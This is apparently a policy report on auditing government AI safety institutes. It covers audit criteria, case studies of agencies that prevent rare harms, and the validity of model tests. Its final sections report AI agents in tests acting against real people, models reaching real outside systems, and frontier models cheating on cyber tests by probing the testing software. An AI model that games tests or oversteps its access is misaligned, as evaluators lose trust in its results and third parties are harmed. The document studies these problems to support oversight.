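| 1. The institute gets the model | Did it get every model it asked for, early enough to test before release? | Log of access requests, with dates |
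| 2. It tests the model well | Did the tests measure the risks they were designed to measure? | Test plans and results, which outside experts review |
| 3. It finds a weakness | How many serious weaknesses did it find? | Register of weaknesses |
| 4. It tells someone able to act | Did each report reach a person who could get the weakness fixed? | Dated correspondence with developers |
| 5. That party acts | What share of serious weaknesses did developers fix, and how quickly? | Developers' written replies |
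| 6. The fix holds | Does the same attack, or a slight variation, work six months later? | Results of repeat tests |
| 7. Harm becomes less likely | Would the weakness probably have led to harm without the institute's work? | Developers' own test records, alongside reports of real misuse |

Auditors need outside expertise to check the quality of tests and separate methods to estimate the effect on harm. Checking the other links mostly takes careful record-keeping.

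The records are probably better for the early links than for the later ones. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) said that the American centre's agreements with developers and other partners provide for access to models before and after release, permission to try to break safeguards, and confidential sharing of results so that developers can make improvements. It didn't list a duty for developers to tell the centre what they fixed. Unless the centre asks and records the answers, an auditor will struggle to find evidence beyond link 4.

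An auditor who stops once the institute has found weaknesses has measured only outputs. The invented figures below show how misleading that can be.

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses found | 40 | 15 |
| Reported to someone able to act | 30 | 14 |
| Fixed | 12 | 12 |
| Fix still working after six months | 5 | 11 |

Institute A found almost three times as many weaknesses as institute B, but institute B's work led to more than twice as many lasting fixes. The number of weaknesses found can also rise simply because developers have become careless, or fall because they have become better at testing their own models.

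GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, part of the Yellow Book, suggests measuring aviation safety outcomes by the share of problems that inspectors find corrected when they return. The equivalent for an AI institute is the share of weaknesses that are still fixed when it retests, but this doesn't answer the question in link 7.

The seven links cover only an institute's work with developers to fix weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes that work as one of three routes to impact, along with informing governments and turning research into international standards and good practice. A test that finds no weakness achieves nothing through the seven links, but it could still help a minister who needs to know whether a new model is dangerous. An auditor should draw a separate theory of change for each route, or state that the audit leaves some of them out.

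### Where criteria come from

If a law sets a target, the auditor can normally use it as it stands. A June 2026 bill would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by law (House Science Committee, 2026). Without such a law, auditors have to find criteria elsewhere. The Yellow Book's examples include a body's own goals, its contracts, expert opinion, its past performance and the performance of similar bodies.

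Founding documents show what a government wanted when it first funded its institute. In November 2023 the British government gave its new institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. According to NIST, the original American institute was meant to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI. These aims are too vague to use directly as audit standards, but they show which risks worried ministers and officials.

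A business case is usually more useful. British departments write one to get approval for spending, and it should explain what the money will buy, what benefits to expect and how to check whether they occurred. It is good evidence because officials write it before they know the results. Business cases are often unpublished, but the National Audit Office can ask to see them.

The institute's former parent department, DSIT, also set standards for judging its own programmes. In its first evaluation strategy, published on 11 February 2025, DSIT (2025) committed to putting evaluation plans in business cases and listing every evaluation on a government register. Programmes with total budgets above £40 million that needed approval from its investment committee were to have a steering group to challenge the evaluation. DSIT expected an evaluation to cost roughly 1% to 10% of a programme's budget,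 depending on what was proportionate. For the institute, that would be between £660,000 and £6.6 million a year.

An auditor could ask whether the institute had an evaluation plan, a steering group and a budget near that range. The auditor would first need to check which rules applied, because the institute already existed when DSIT introduced them. The strategy is a reasonable standard for the 17 months before July 2026, when the Cabinet Office, which the strategy doesn't bind, took over the institute.

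DSIT also gave three reasons why science and technology programmes are hard to evaluate: counterfactuals are difficult to establish, benefits can take years or decades, and the links between programmes and outcomes are indirect. The delay is less of a problem for model tests, since a developer can sometimes improve a safeguard within weeks. The other two difficulties still apply, and they are good reasons to start collecting evidence early. For example, whenever the institute reports a weakness, it could ask the developer what it already knew, which auditors would find much harder to establish two years later.

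Ministers sometimes make firm promises. In February 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, promised Parliament that the institute would be a leader in testing models from any country, whether or not their weights are public. An auditor could list the most capable models released since then, including Chinese and open-weight ones, and check how many the institute tested. But ministers also make statements to win support, so if a statement conflicts with a business case, an auditor should give more weight to the business case.

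When nobody has set a target, an auditor can use comparable bodies as a benchmark. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If AI developers take much longer to deal with weaknesses in their models, an auditor could ask why. The delay may be justified, because changing how a model behaves can be harder than correcting a line of code. The British and American institutes are also an obvious pair to compare, but their aims have grown further apart.

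### When the aims change

In February 2025, Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. His account was mostly right, but the government's 2023 plans for the institute had included tests for biased outputs and discrimination. Kyle also announced a new team on criminal misuse, so the institute's remit changed slightly, but its main work stayed the same.

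The American change in June 2025 went much further. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, reported at the time that the centre's new tasks included serving as industry's main point of contact for testing, concentrating on national security risks and tracking international competition. By March 2026, the first of the five focus areas in NIST's presentation was the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy".

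The second American renaming, in autumn 2026, matters much less. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" or "SI". CAISI became CAISSI, but NIST now gives the centre almost the same tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". An auditor can mostly ignore the change, except when searching for records.

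A body's aims can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2026 NIST announced that the centre had renegotiated its agreements with developers to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. An auditor would need to read both versions. The following month, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) referred to reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. If those reports are right, it would be unfair to criticise the centre's staff for publishing little after the order. Auditors should ask to see the order and find out who gave it.

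If an institute's aims have changed, an auditor can judge its work by the aims it had at the time, by its current aims, or by both. Using the earlier aims is fairest to the staff, who could not have known what a later minister would want, but the report might then spend most of its pages on goals the government has dropped. Current aims are more useful for deciding what to do next, but they are a poor standard for judging past work. Using them could also let ministers escape criticism by changing the aims before a bad report came out.

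For the American centre, it makes sense to judge each year's work by that year's aims and use the current aims to decide what to recommend. For example, the institute had a broad safety mandate in 2024, so if it neglected to test whether AI systems could escape human control, an auditor could fairly ask why. The current task list does not mention loss of control, so an auditor could hardly blame the centre for omitting these tests in 2026, but could still tell Congress if no other agency was doing them.

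Some criteria can stay the same throughout. The British and American institutes have both tested models for cyber and biological risks under every name they have had, so auditors can compare how quickly they reported the weaknesses they found from year to year. These criteria cover most of the UK institute's work, and the auditor needs to treat only bias and criminal misuse separately. Kyle told Parliament that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias. The auditor could usefully check who does so now that the government has divided up that department's work.

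### Turning a vague aim into a test

The UK institute says its purpose is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Almost any briefing would achieve that to some extent. To turn this purpose into a criterion, an auditor has to specify who should understand what, and how their understanding would show in their work.

The institute's research agenda answers part of this. It aims to keep important decision makers up to date on the safety of advanced AI so that they can choose well-targeted policies. An auditor should therefore look at decisions. It could list the ten most important decisions that British ministers took about AI risk over two years, and ask for the advice they received on each. A testable criterion would be:

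*For at least eight of the ten decisions, ministers received the institute's relevant findings before they decided, and the advice described those findings correctly.*

Using eight decisions is a matter of judgement, and another auditor might choose seven or nine. Settling the number and the list before reading the advice matters more. Officials outside the institute should help to choose the list, because the institute would naturally suggest decisions it had influenced.

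Meeting this criterion would show that the findings reached ministers, but not that they made any difference, because officials sometimes cite research to support what they had already decided. Auditors can compare drafts of the advice from before and after the institute's briefing, and ask officials what they would have recommended without it. Interviews alone are weak evidence, much less convincing than a recommendation that changed the day after a briefing, because people are often polite about colleagues and bad at imagining what they would otherwise have done.

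### Discussing the criteria with the institute

ISSAI 3000 requires auditors to discuss their criteria with the body they are auditing, although the auditors make the final choice. This discussion is particularly important for an AI institute because few of the criteria come from law. Under the Yellow Book, auditors should also give the audited body's managers an overview of the objectives, scope and methods, unless doing so would seriously damage the evidence.

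The institute will probably object that it can't make a developer fix anything. That is fair, so the criteria should separate what the institute controls from what it can only influence. It can report weaknesses promptly, ask for a reply and test the model again. Auditors should still publish the share of weaknesses that developers fixed, because Parliament needs to know it. But if the share is low even though the institute did all it could, the fault may lie with the developers or with the institute's lack of powers.

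The institute may also know things that would improve the criteria. For example, some weaknesses have no complete fix, so a developer might instead watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. The auditor would then have to decide whether that counts as fixing the weakness and how to test whether it works.

This discussion works best before the auditors see the results, when neither side knows which criteria would make the institute look good. INTOSAI accepts that auditors sometimes develop more detailed criteria during the audit, especially on complex subjects. If they do, the report should explain what changed and why. If the institute still disagrees with a criterion, the auditors can print its objection beside their finding.

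## How auditors have judged other agencies that prevent rare harms

An AI safety institute succeeds when something bad doesn't happen, which makes it hard to judge even with good audit criteria. Airport security officers, biological attack monitors and cyber defenders are hard to judge for the same reason, and auditors have examined all of them. Workplace safety inspectors are easier to judge, because injuries at work are common enough to count.

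### Behaviour detection at American airports

In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began SPOT, a nationwide programme in which officers watched passengers at airport checkpoints for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers gave points for each sign, and a passenger with enough points had to undergo a pat-down and a bag search while officers asked casual questions. If the passenger then scored higher, or had something like a false passport, the officers called the police. By 2012 about 3,000 officers worked at 176 airports, and SPOT cost about $200 million a year.

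GAO reported in 2010 that TSA had introduced SPOT nationwide before anyone had validated its scientific basis. Members of Congress later asked for an update, which became GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). The auditors asked whether the evidence supported using behaviour to identify threats, and whether TSA had the data to tell if SPOT worked.

The auditors started with published research. Four meta-analyses had combined the results of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. In those studies, people who watched for behavioural signs detected deception 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

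The auditors then analysed two years of records from 49 airports. Officers referred between 0 and 26 passengers for a search per 160 hours worked. The airport where officers worked explained more of this variation than their experience or performance scores did. TSA suggested that this was because airports have different kinds of passengers and airlines, but it couldn't supply the data to check. The auditors also interviewed 25 randomly chosen officers, and 21 said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently.

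Officers at these airports made about 61,000 referrals. They passed about 8,700 of these passengers to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of everyone referred. TSA's database had six categories for the reason for arrest, including drugs, outstanding warrants and undeclared currency, but none for terrorism. A low arrest rate doesn't prove SPOT was useless, because anyone looking for very rare attackers will stop many innocent people. The bigger problem was that TSA rarely heard what became of its cases. Officials said other agencies had received 50 to 60 referrals to investigate for links to terrorism, but TSA had no way of knowing whether any of those links were real.

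TSA's best evidence was a study that its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had commissioned and published in 2011. The researchers compared passengers whom officers chose using the points system with passengers whom they chose at random. They concluded that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. GAO obtained the data and found several reasons to distrust the comparison:

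- Officers knew which passengers were random choices, so they may have searched them less carefully.
- SPOT passengers entered the search with the points that had triggered it, while random passengers had few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so SPOT passengers were closer to an arrest from the start.
- TSA collected 61% of its random sample between July and September, but only 33% of its SPOT sample, although the mix of travellers changes with the season.
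- At one airport, officers called out numbers that felt random to them, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh passenger.

GAO also reran the study's analysis of individual signs. The DHS contractor had reported that 14 of 41 signs were more common among high-risk passengers. GAO found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among low-risk passengers, none of which the contractor had reported. Even these results were doubtful because the database behind them was unreliable.

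The auditors concluded that, ten years after developing SPOT, TSA could not show that the programme identified dangerous passengers. They recommended that TSA limit the programme's funding until the agency had scientifically valid evidence. They did not claim that SPOT had missed an attacker, and they had no way to measure whether its officers deterred anyone.

DHS rejected the recommendation. It called part of GAO's analysis misleading, argued that much of the research had little to do with airports, and warned that removing one layer of security might weaken the others. The objection to the research has some merit, since a volunteer who lies in an experiment has much less to hide than a terrorist. GAO replied that some of the studies involved high stakes, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. But DHS was responsible for producing better evidence from airports, and its attempt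 had failed.

Because DHS refused, GAO took the matter to Congress. In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36, and in 2017 it gave GAO 178 sources to support them. In a follow-up that July, GAO found that 175 of the sources gave no valid evidence for any specific sign. The other three supported eight of the 36 signs. TSA ended the separate programme in the 2017 fiscal year and moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million to ordinary screening. GAO reported that TSA officials called GAO's recommendation one of several factors in earlier cuts to officer numbers, so the audit was probably only partly responsible.

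An agency's record of following auditors' recommendations can be a poor guide to whether its programmes work. By October 2013 TSA had carried out ten of the eleven recommendations that GAO made in 2010. It had better procedures, a better database and a plan for measuring performance, but it still didn't know whether SPOT worked.

### BioWatch

BioWatch is a system for detecting an airborne biological attack on an American city. DHS set it up in 2003, not long after letters containing anthrax killed five people, and installed the first equipment within 80 days of the president's announcement. By 2015, about 600 collectors in more than 30 cities were drawing air through filters. Staff took the filters to laboratories, which tested them for the DNA of five dangerous agents. Results took 12 to 36 hours, and the system cost nearly $87 million a year.

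GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) examined whether DHS knew what its existing biosurveillance system could detect. Some of the system's equipment was nearing the end of its life, and DHS was considering upgrades. The auditors reviewed test reports and computer models with help from outside experts in microbiology and in how airborne particles behave. They also looked at how DHS had tested a failed replacement and which technology might work in a future one.

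From 2003 to 2014 BioWatch produced 149 positive results, and officials linked none of them to an attack. Bacteria that live naturally in parts of the United States can set it off. This record provides very little evidence about whether the system works, because a good detector or a bad one could have produced it. It also doesn't show that the danger was low. Even if the chance of an attack were an alarming one in ten every year, there would still be a 28% chance of twelve years without one (0.9 multiplied by itself twelve times).

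DHS couldn't release live anthrax in a city to test its detectors, so it relied on four main tests. In one, a laboratory checked whether a complete detector could find killed versions of four of the five agents in a test chamber. The other three examined components, for example by measuring how well the filter trapped particles. None of the four tested a network of detectors across a city, where wind and pollution could affect the result.

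GAO accepted that some of these limits were unavoidable. Its main criticism was that DHS had nothing to compare the results with. Officials said BioWatch was meant to detect attacks large enough to make 10,000 people ill, but in 12 years they had never worked out how sensitive each detector had to be for the whole network to do that. So a laboratory could report the lowest concentration of spores that a detector picked up, but nobody could tell whether it was low enough to meet that goal.

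DHS officials replied that computer models filled this gap. The auditors found that one set of models described hypothetical systems with collectors in ideal places. DHS used another set to choose sites for the real collectors, but that set covered only one of the five agents and relied on a 2004 test of a somewhat different system.

GAO recommended that DHS hold off on upgrading BioWatch until it had set performance requirements, assessed the system against them and stated how much uncertainty remained. DHS agreed, but suggested that it had already done much of this work. GAO pointed out that BioWatch officials had told its auditors the opposite.

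GAO eventually closed this recommendation as "not implemented". DHS cancelled one upgrade in 2018, and in March 2024 it abandoned a planned replacement after tests and other assessments showed that the key technologies were not mature enough. GAO had also recommended better testing of new equipment, and it counted these two decisions as evidence that DHS had listened. The audit may therefore have helped DHS avoid buying equipment that didn't work, although DHS never fully established what the old equipment could do. An agency's formal reply is a poor guide to what it will do, since DHS rejected GAO's advice on SPOT but eventually followed it, and accepted the main advice on BioWatch but did not carry it out.

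An AI institute that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon faces a similar problem, because it can't let a real attacker try. A minister will learn little from a model's score of 60% on a biology test unless the institute has decided beforehand how much help would be dangerous.

### The UK's National Cyber Security Programme

The closest British case is the National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019), which assessed whether the Cabinet Office was coordinating the £1.3 billion programme effectively. The programme supported a broader strategy with 12 intended outcomes, such as a significant reduction in the impact of cybercrime. The auditors examined how officials had set up the programme, where the money had gone and what the government's own performance data showed.

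Departments reported that at least 80% of their projects were on track for 11 of the programme's 12 objectives, but the Cabinet Office had high confidence that it would achieve only one of the 12 intended outcomes by 2021, the ability to manage cyber incidents. It had moderate confidence in its evidence on four other outcomes and low confidence in its evidence on six. The auditors could not publish the progress on these ten for security reasons, and they left the twelfth outcome out of the analysis.

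The Cabinet Office planned to track 326 measures but was not yet collecting 107 of them. Only 14% of its planned measures of impact were quantitative, and another 23% were officials' own ratings of red, amber or green. The auditors found little evidence to support the early ratings.

Much of this went back to how the programme began. The Treasury set the funding in 2015, before the strategy existed, and the Cabinet Office never wrote a business case for the programme as a whole. An earlier £860 million programme, which ran from 2011 to 2016, had left no baseline, so officials could not say how secure the country had been at the start. The National Audit Office's *Update on the National Cyber Security Programme* (2014) was fairly positive about the earlier programme and praised its "good progress", but had already reported that officials couldn't yet show a clear link between its many outputs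 and any overall benefit.

One part of the newer programme, Active Cyber Defence, did have figures. It is a set of mostly automated measures for blocking common attacks. One of its tools blocked 54.5 million fake emails in 2017-18. The average time to close a website that impersonated the government fell from 42 hours to 9, and the UK's share of the world's phishing attacks fell from 5.3% to 2.2% between June 2016 and December 2018. The Cabinet Office increased funding for this work because of its success.

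These figures are much better than a count of projects on track, but they don't show that fewer people lost money. Britain's share of phishing could fall because criminals moved to servers in other countries, or because phishing grew faster elsewhere. The auditors noted that the government was still developing a baseline for the overall size of the problem. Once criminals realised that the government was blocking their fake emails, they set up fake government websites to send them from, and officials had to build another tool. People who try to get past an AI model's safeguards adapt in much the same way, so a count of blocked attempts could rise while the danger stayed the same.

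The auditors concluded that the programme had started with "inadequate baselines" for allocating money, setting priorities or measuring progress, which made it hard to say whether the programme would provide value for money. They recommended that the Cabinet Office find out which parts had the greatest effect and use the findings to plan for after 2021.

MPs questioned the head of the civil service and two other senior officials at a Public Accounts Committee (2019) hearing on 1 April. In June the committee criticised the National Cyber Security Strategy for "a weak evidence base and lack of business case", as Trendall (2019) reported in *Government cybersecurity strategy lacks clear objectives, MPs say*. According to Computer Weekly's *National Cyber Security Strategy mostly failing, says PAC report*, the Cabinet Office told MPs that it had never intended to achieve all 12 outcomes, and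 it could not say how many it did intend to achieve. Officials can give that answer if nobody has fixed the targets in advance. By the time the government formally replied to the committee in October, the Cabinet Office had published a progress report on the strategy's outcomes, which it had failed to do in the programme's first two years.

### Two more recent audits

In October 2024 the US transport department's inspector general published an audit of how a safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), identified and resolved problems in Boeing's production. The auditors concluded that the FAA's oversight was not effective, partly because it did not use data to decide which parts of Boeing's operations to check most closely. The FAA accepted all 16 recommendations. The audit assessed the regulator's processes and did not estimate how many accidents better oversight would prevent.

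The NAO came closer to measuring results in *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025), an audit of the government's own defences rather than of a regulator. The auditors asked whether efforts to protect departments were keeping pace with the threat. They had evidence that their colleagues lacked in 2019, because the government had since started having independent assessors check departments' most important computer systems against a common standard. In 2023-24 the assessors examined 58 systems and found serious gaps, including in basic controls. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable those were. The auditors concluded that the government would miss its target of protecting its most important functions by 2025.

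On 10 March, the Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned four officials about the findings. MPs then reported a "significant gap" between the threat and the government's response, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The government sent its formal reply in September. In a later evidence session, the government's deputy chief information security officer described "extremely low levels of resilience" and cited both the NAO and the committee (UK Parliament transcript).

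In 2019 officials argued about which outcomes they were supposed to achieve. An independent assessor's finding that a particular system is weak is harder to dispute. The government can repeat these assessments to see whether its systems have become harder to attack, although the assessments don't show how many attacks succeed.

### Randomised workplace inspections in California

Sometimes researchers can measure an agency's effect on harm directly. Workplace safety inspectors mostly visit workplaces where there has been a complaint or a violation. These are more dangerous than average, so simply comparing them with other workplaces could make inspections look harmful. But from the 1990s California's inspectorate also chose some workplaces at random, according to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*.

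In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) tested whether inspections worked. They matched 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the inspectorate could have chosen but didn't. They compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups, using claims from the workers' compensation system, which pays people who get hurt at work.

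Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries than the others and 26% lower compensation costs. Together, these figures imply that the average injury cost about 19% less at the inspected workplaces. This makes it less likely that employers simply discouraged people from making claims after an inspection. Employers can hide a cut finger more easily than a crushed hand, so hidden claims would probably have removed the cheap injuries and raised the average cost.

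The researchers also checked whether inspections harmed businesses, since critics of regulation often say inspections destroy jobs. They found no detectable effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of survival. A study of this size could miss a small loss of jobs, but a large one is unlikely.

The result seems to hold outside California. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes the same three researchers' large study of federal inspections at workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. In a 2023 paper on that programme, they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9%.

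### Why model tests are harder to study

The California study worked partly because the state had hundreds of similar workplaces and injuries were frequent. When there are few injuries, chance can easily produce a fall as small as 9%. On a simple calculation that treats injuries as independent events, the uninspected group would need about 900 of them before a 9% gap could be distinguished from chance. Random selection made the comparison fair. Using data from the compensation system also helped, because inspectors have an interest in finding that inspections work.

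Model testing has hardly any of these advantages. A few developers make the most capable models, and those models differ considerably. Institutes rightly test the models that worry them most, but those models would probably differ from the rest even without testing. A biological attack aided by an AI model would be extremely rare. Cyber attacks that use AI are much more common, but investigators often can't tell which model the attackers used, let alone whether an institute could have found the weakness that let them use it.

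Comparing tested AI models with untested ones could also understate how useful the institute is. A developer that learns of a weakness in one model may fix it in all its models, and its competitors may copy the fix, so the institute's work would make untested models safer too. This problem mostly doesn't arise with California's factories, because an inspector who makes one factory fit a guard to a saw does little for the factory across town.

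An institute could choose some of its less urgent tests at random, for instance from among the many open-weight models it would otherwise ignore. This would let it estimate how common weaknesses are in models that nobody had singled out. But there would still be too few cases of actual harm to count, so an auditor needs other methods to estimate how much risk the institute has removed.

### When an agency cannot know whether it works

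GAO's audits of behaviour detection and BioWatch, and the NAO's 2019 audit of Britain's cyber programme, showed that the agencies had no good way of knowing whether their programmes worked, though they did not prove that the programmes had failed. TSA had never run a valid test of its main tool. DHS had tested BioWatch but had no standard for judging whether the results were good enough to rely on in an attack, and the Cabinet Office had no baseline for measuring progress in making Britain more secure.

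Legislators must decide how to respond to a finding like this. Agencies tend to argue that a lack of proof is no reason to cut a programme that might be stopping a disaster. Auditors tend to reply that the same argument could be used to defend any programme, however useless. GAO wanted TSA to limit spending on SPOT, while the NAO mainly asked for better evidence and planning. The difference seems reasonable, because decades of research suggested that SPOT's method barely worked, whereas parts of the cyber programme had visible results.

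An AI safety institute's findings are easier to check than TSA's hunches about nervous passengers were. If the institute's testers find a way past a model's safeguards, the developer can try the same attack. It would therefore be a mistake to close a three-year-old institute just because it can't yet show that it has reduced harm. But TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT by the 2013 audit, and an institute that still lacks basic evidence after ten years will deserve the same treatment.

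### Records to keep from the first day

Each of these audits suggests records that an institute could start keeping immediately. Most take little work if staff make them when they run the test.

| What to record | What it would show | Where the lack of it caused trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Before each test, the result that would count as dangerous, with reasons | Whether the test is sensitive enough for its purpose | BioWatch |
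| Results of a standard set of attacks on every major model, with the time each one took | Whether safeguards are getting stronger | Cyber programme |
| Separate severity ratings by two testers for a sample of weaknesses | Whether "serious" means the same to everyone | SPOT |
| The developer's reply to each report, and the result of a later retest | Whether anything changed | SPOT |
| False alarms, and weaknesses that others found in models the institute had already tested | How often the institute is wrong | BioWatch |
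| Models that the institute didn't test, and why | Whether tested and untested models are comparable | SPOT's validation study |

The standard set of attacks is the nearest thing to a baseline. Suppose testers need two hours to get past a developer's safeguards one January, and twenty hours to get past those on its newest model a year later. The institute would have good evidence that the safeguards had improved, though not that it had caused the improvement. If it had not timed its attacks in the first year, it would have nothing to compare the twenty hours with.

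Attacks go out of date as developers learn to block them, so the institute will have to replace some every year. It should run the old and new sets side by side on at least one model before retiring any attacks. Statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods used to measure inflation, because otherwise they couldn't tell a change in prices from a change in the basket.

Measurement also needs a budget, and someone has to check that agencies spend it. The Cabinet Office told departments to spend 2% to 10% of their cyber programme money on measuring performance, but the National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office wasn't checking whether they did.

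The existing institutes missed the chance to measure a baseline on their first day, but they can recover part of it. Testers could run today's standard attacks on open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. They can do the same with closed models only if the developer has kept the old version and will let them use it. Developers often withdraw old models, so an institute that wants these comparisons should ask for access soon.

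## Checking whether the institute's tests are valid and safely run

Good records of an institute's work are of little use if its tests are poor. A test is valid if it measures what testers say it measures, and reliable if it gives roughly the same result when repeated. Auditors can check a test without being able to build one, much as an inspector can send a hospital laboratory two halves of the same blood sample under different names and compare the results.

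Auditors should also check that testing is safe. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the UK institute's tests took action against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

### Reading the test files

An auditor can start by asking for a list of every model test the institute has run, then read some of the files in full. The auditor, not the institute, should choose which files to read. The sample should include the tests that mattered most to ministers and a random selection from the rest. For the American centre, which has run 40 or more tests, a dozen files would be a reasonable sample.

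The list may be incomplete even if the institute is honest. In summer 2026 the developer Anthropic searched for tests in which its models had got into real outside systems. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote and did in each test run, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission only while preparing files for METR, an outside testing organisation. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An auditor should therefore compare the institute's list with records that someone else keeps, such as computing bills or developers' logs of when testers used their models.

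Each file should hold enough detail for someone outside the team to repeat the test. The British and American institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, published by NIST (2024), is a useful guide, with sections on the design of the agent, the number of attempts at each task and their cost, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and the review of transcripts.

The file should also show what the testers decided before the first run, including how they would score the results and when they would stop. Testers who can stop whenever they like may do so when they get the answer they expected. A flexible stopping rule can still be sound. For example, optstop, a free tool listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, continues testing where results are uncertain and stops once estimates are precise or stable enough. The auditor only has to check that the testers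 chose the rule before they saw the results, which the dates in the institute's software records will usually show.

Outside experts can then repeat a few of the tests. They should get the written method but not the original results. If their results are very different, the original results may be wrong or the written method may leave out something important, and either would be worth reporting. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the experts can still rescore the stored transcripts without seeing the first scores, which checks the scoring but not the design of the test.

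Finally, the auditor can compare the institute's past conclusions with what the models later did. This works better for reassurances than for warnings, which a developer may have acted on. If the institute reported that a model could not complete a certain kind of attack, and someone used the same model to carry one out three months later, the test missed something. One developer's experience suggests that such surprises are likely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged only in later use.

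### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A model that scores 90% on a biology quiz may be no help to someone trying to make a weapon, who mostly needs practical skills that a quiz doesn't cover. An auditor can detect this problem by separately asking several outside biologists what they would infer about the danger from a high score. If they can't say, or give quite different answers, the test is probably measuring the wrong thing.

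An uplift study is more direct. Researchers give some volunteers an AI model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, set both groups the same task, and compare how well they do. These studies are slow and expensive, a small one can easily miss a real difference, and no standard for them has been settled yet. The American centre published a first draft of its guidance on 24 November 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. Auditors could use the draft to think of questions, but judging finished tests against it would be unfair.

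Much other guidance is also new. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its call for comments on a guide to automated tests, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The ten-member international network of institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Since the British and American institutes both belong to the network, auditors can fairly draw criteria from that document for tests the two have run since then.

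### Too little effort and too few runs

Testers can underestimate a model's abilities if they don't try hard enough to draw them out, a process called elicitation. A model may fail a hard task because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong software or too little computing time. In July 2026, MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* reported the institute's advice to always read estimates of cyber risk alongside the computing budget used to produce them. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

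Test results often show when an institute has given up too early. If a model was still solving more tasks each time the testers raised its budget, its final score is a minimum estimate of what it can do. The auditor can also ask how the model scored when the developer ran a similar test. A much higher score suggests that the institute stopped too soon. Auditors need to be careful when judging efficiency, because an institute could halve the cost of each test by running it badly.

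Running a test too few times is a separate problem, because models often give different answers to the same question. NIST's guidance on this is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, a site that covers the US government, the guidance distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Testers sometimes report one and calculate the margin of error for the other.

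Suppose testers ask a model 100 chemistry questions ten times each, and it gets 60% of the 1,000 answers right. Treating those answers as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But if the model always answers a given question the same way, its score on those 100 questions is certain, and the nine repeats of each question add no evidence about how it would do on others. The margin of error for chemistry questions in general is then about 10 points.

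Keller and colleagues recommend that testers state their statistical model openly and show how to separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated attempts. An auditor need only ask which kind of accuracy the institute is claiming and have a statistician check that the margin of error matches that claim.

### Leaked answers and cheating

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include published test questions and their answers. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers. The usual sign is a much higher score on old, public questions than on new ones of similar difficulty. Testers can prevent this by keeping their questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. An auditor should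 check who has had access to an institute's secret questions, including developers who helped set up a test.

Models can also cheat during a test. The UK institute defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or rules that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer. On 21 July 2026 the institute announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. Every model it checked had attempted to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted.

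The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often. The true rates may be higher, because the institute used another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating and knows that this model misses some cases.

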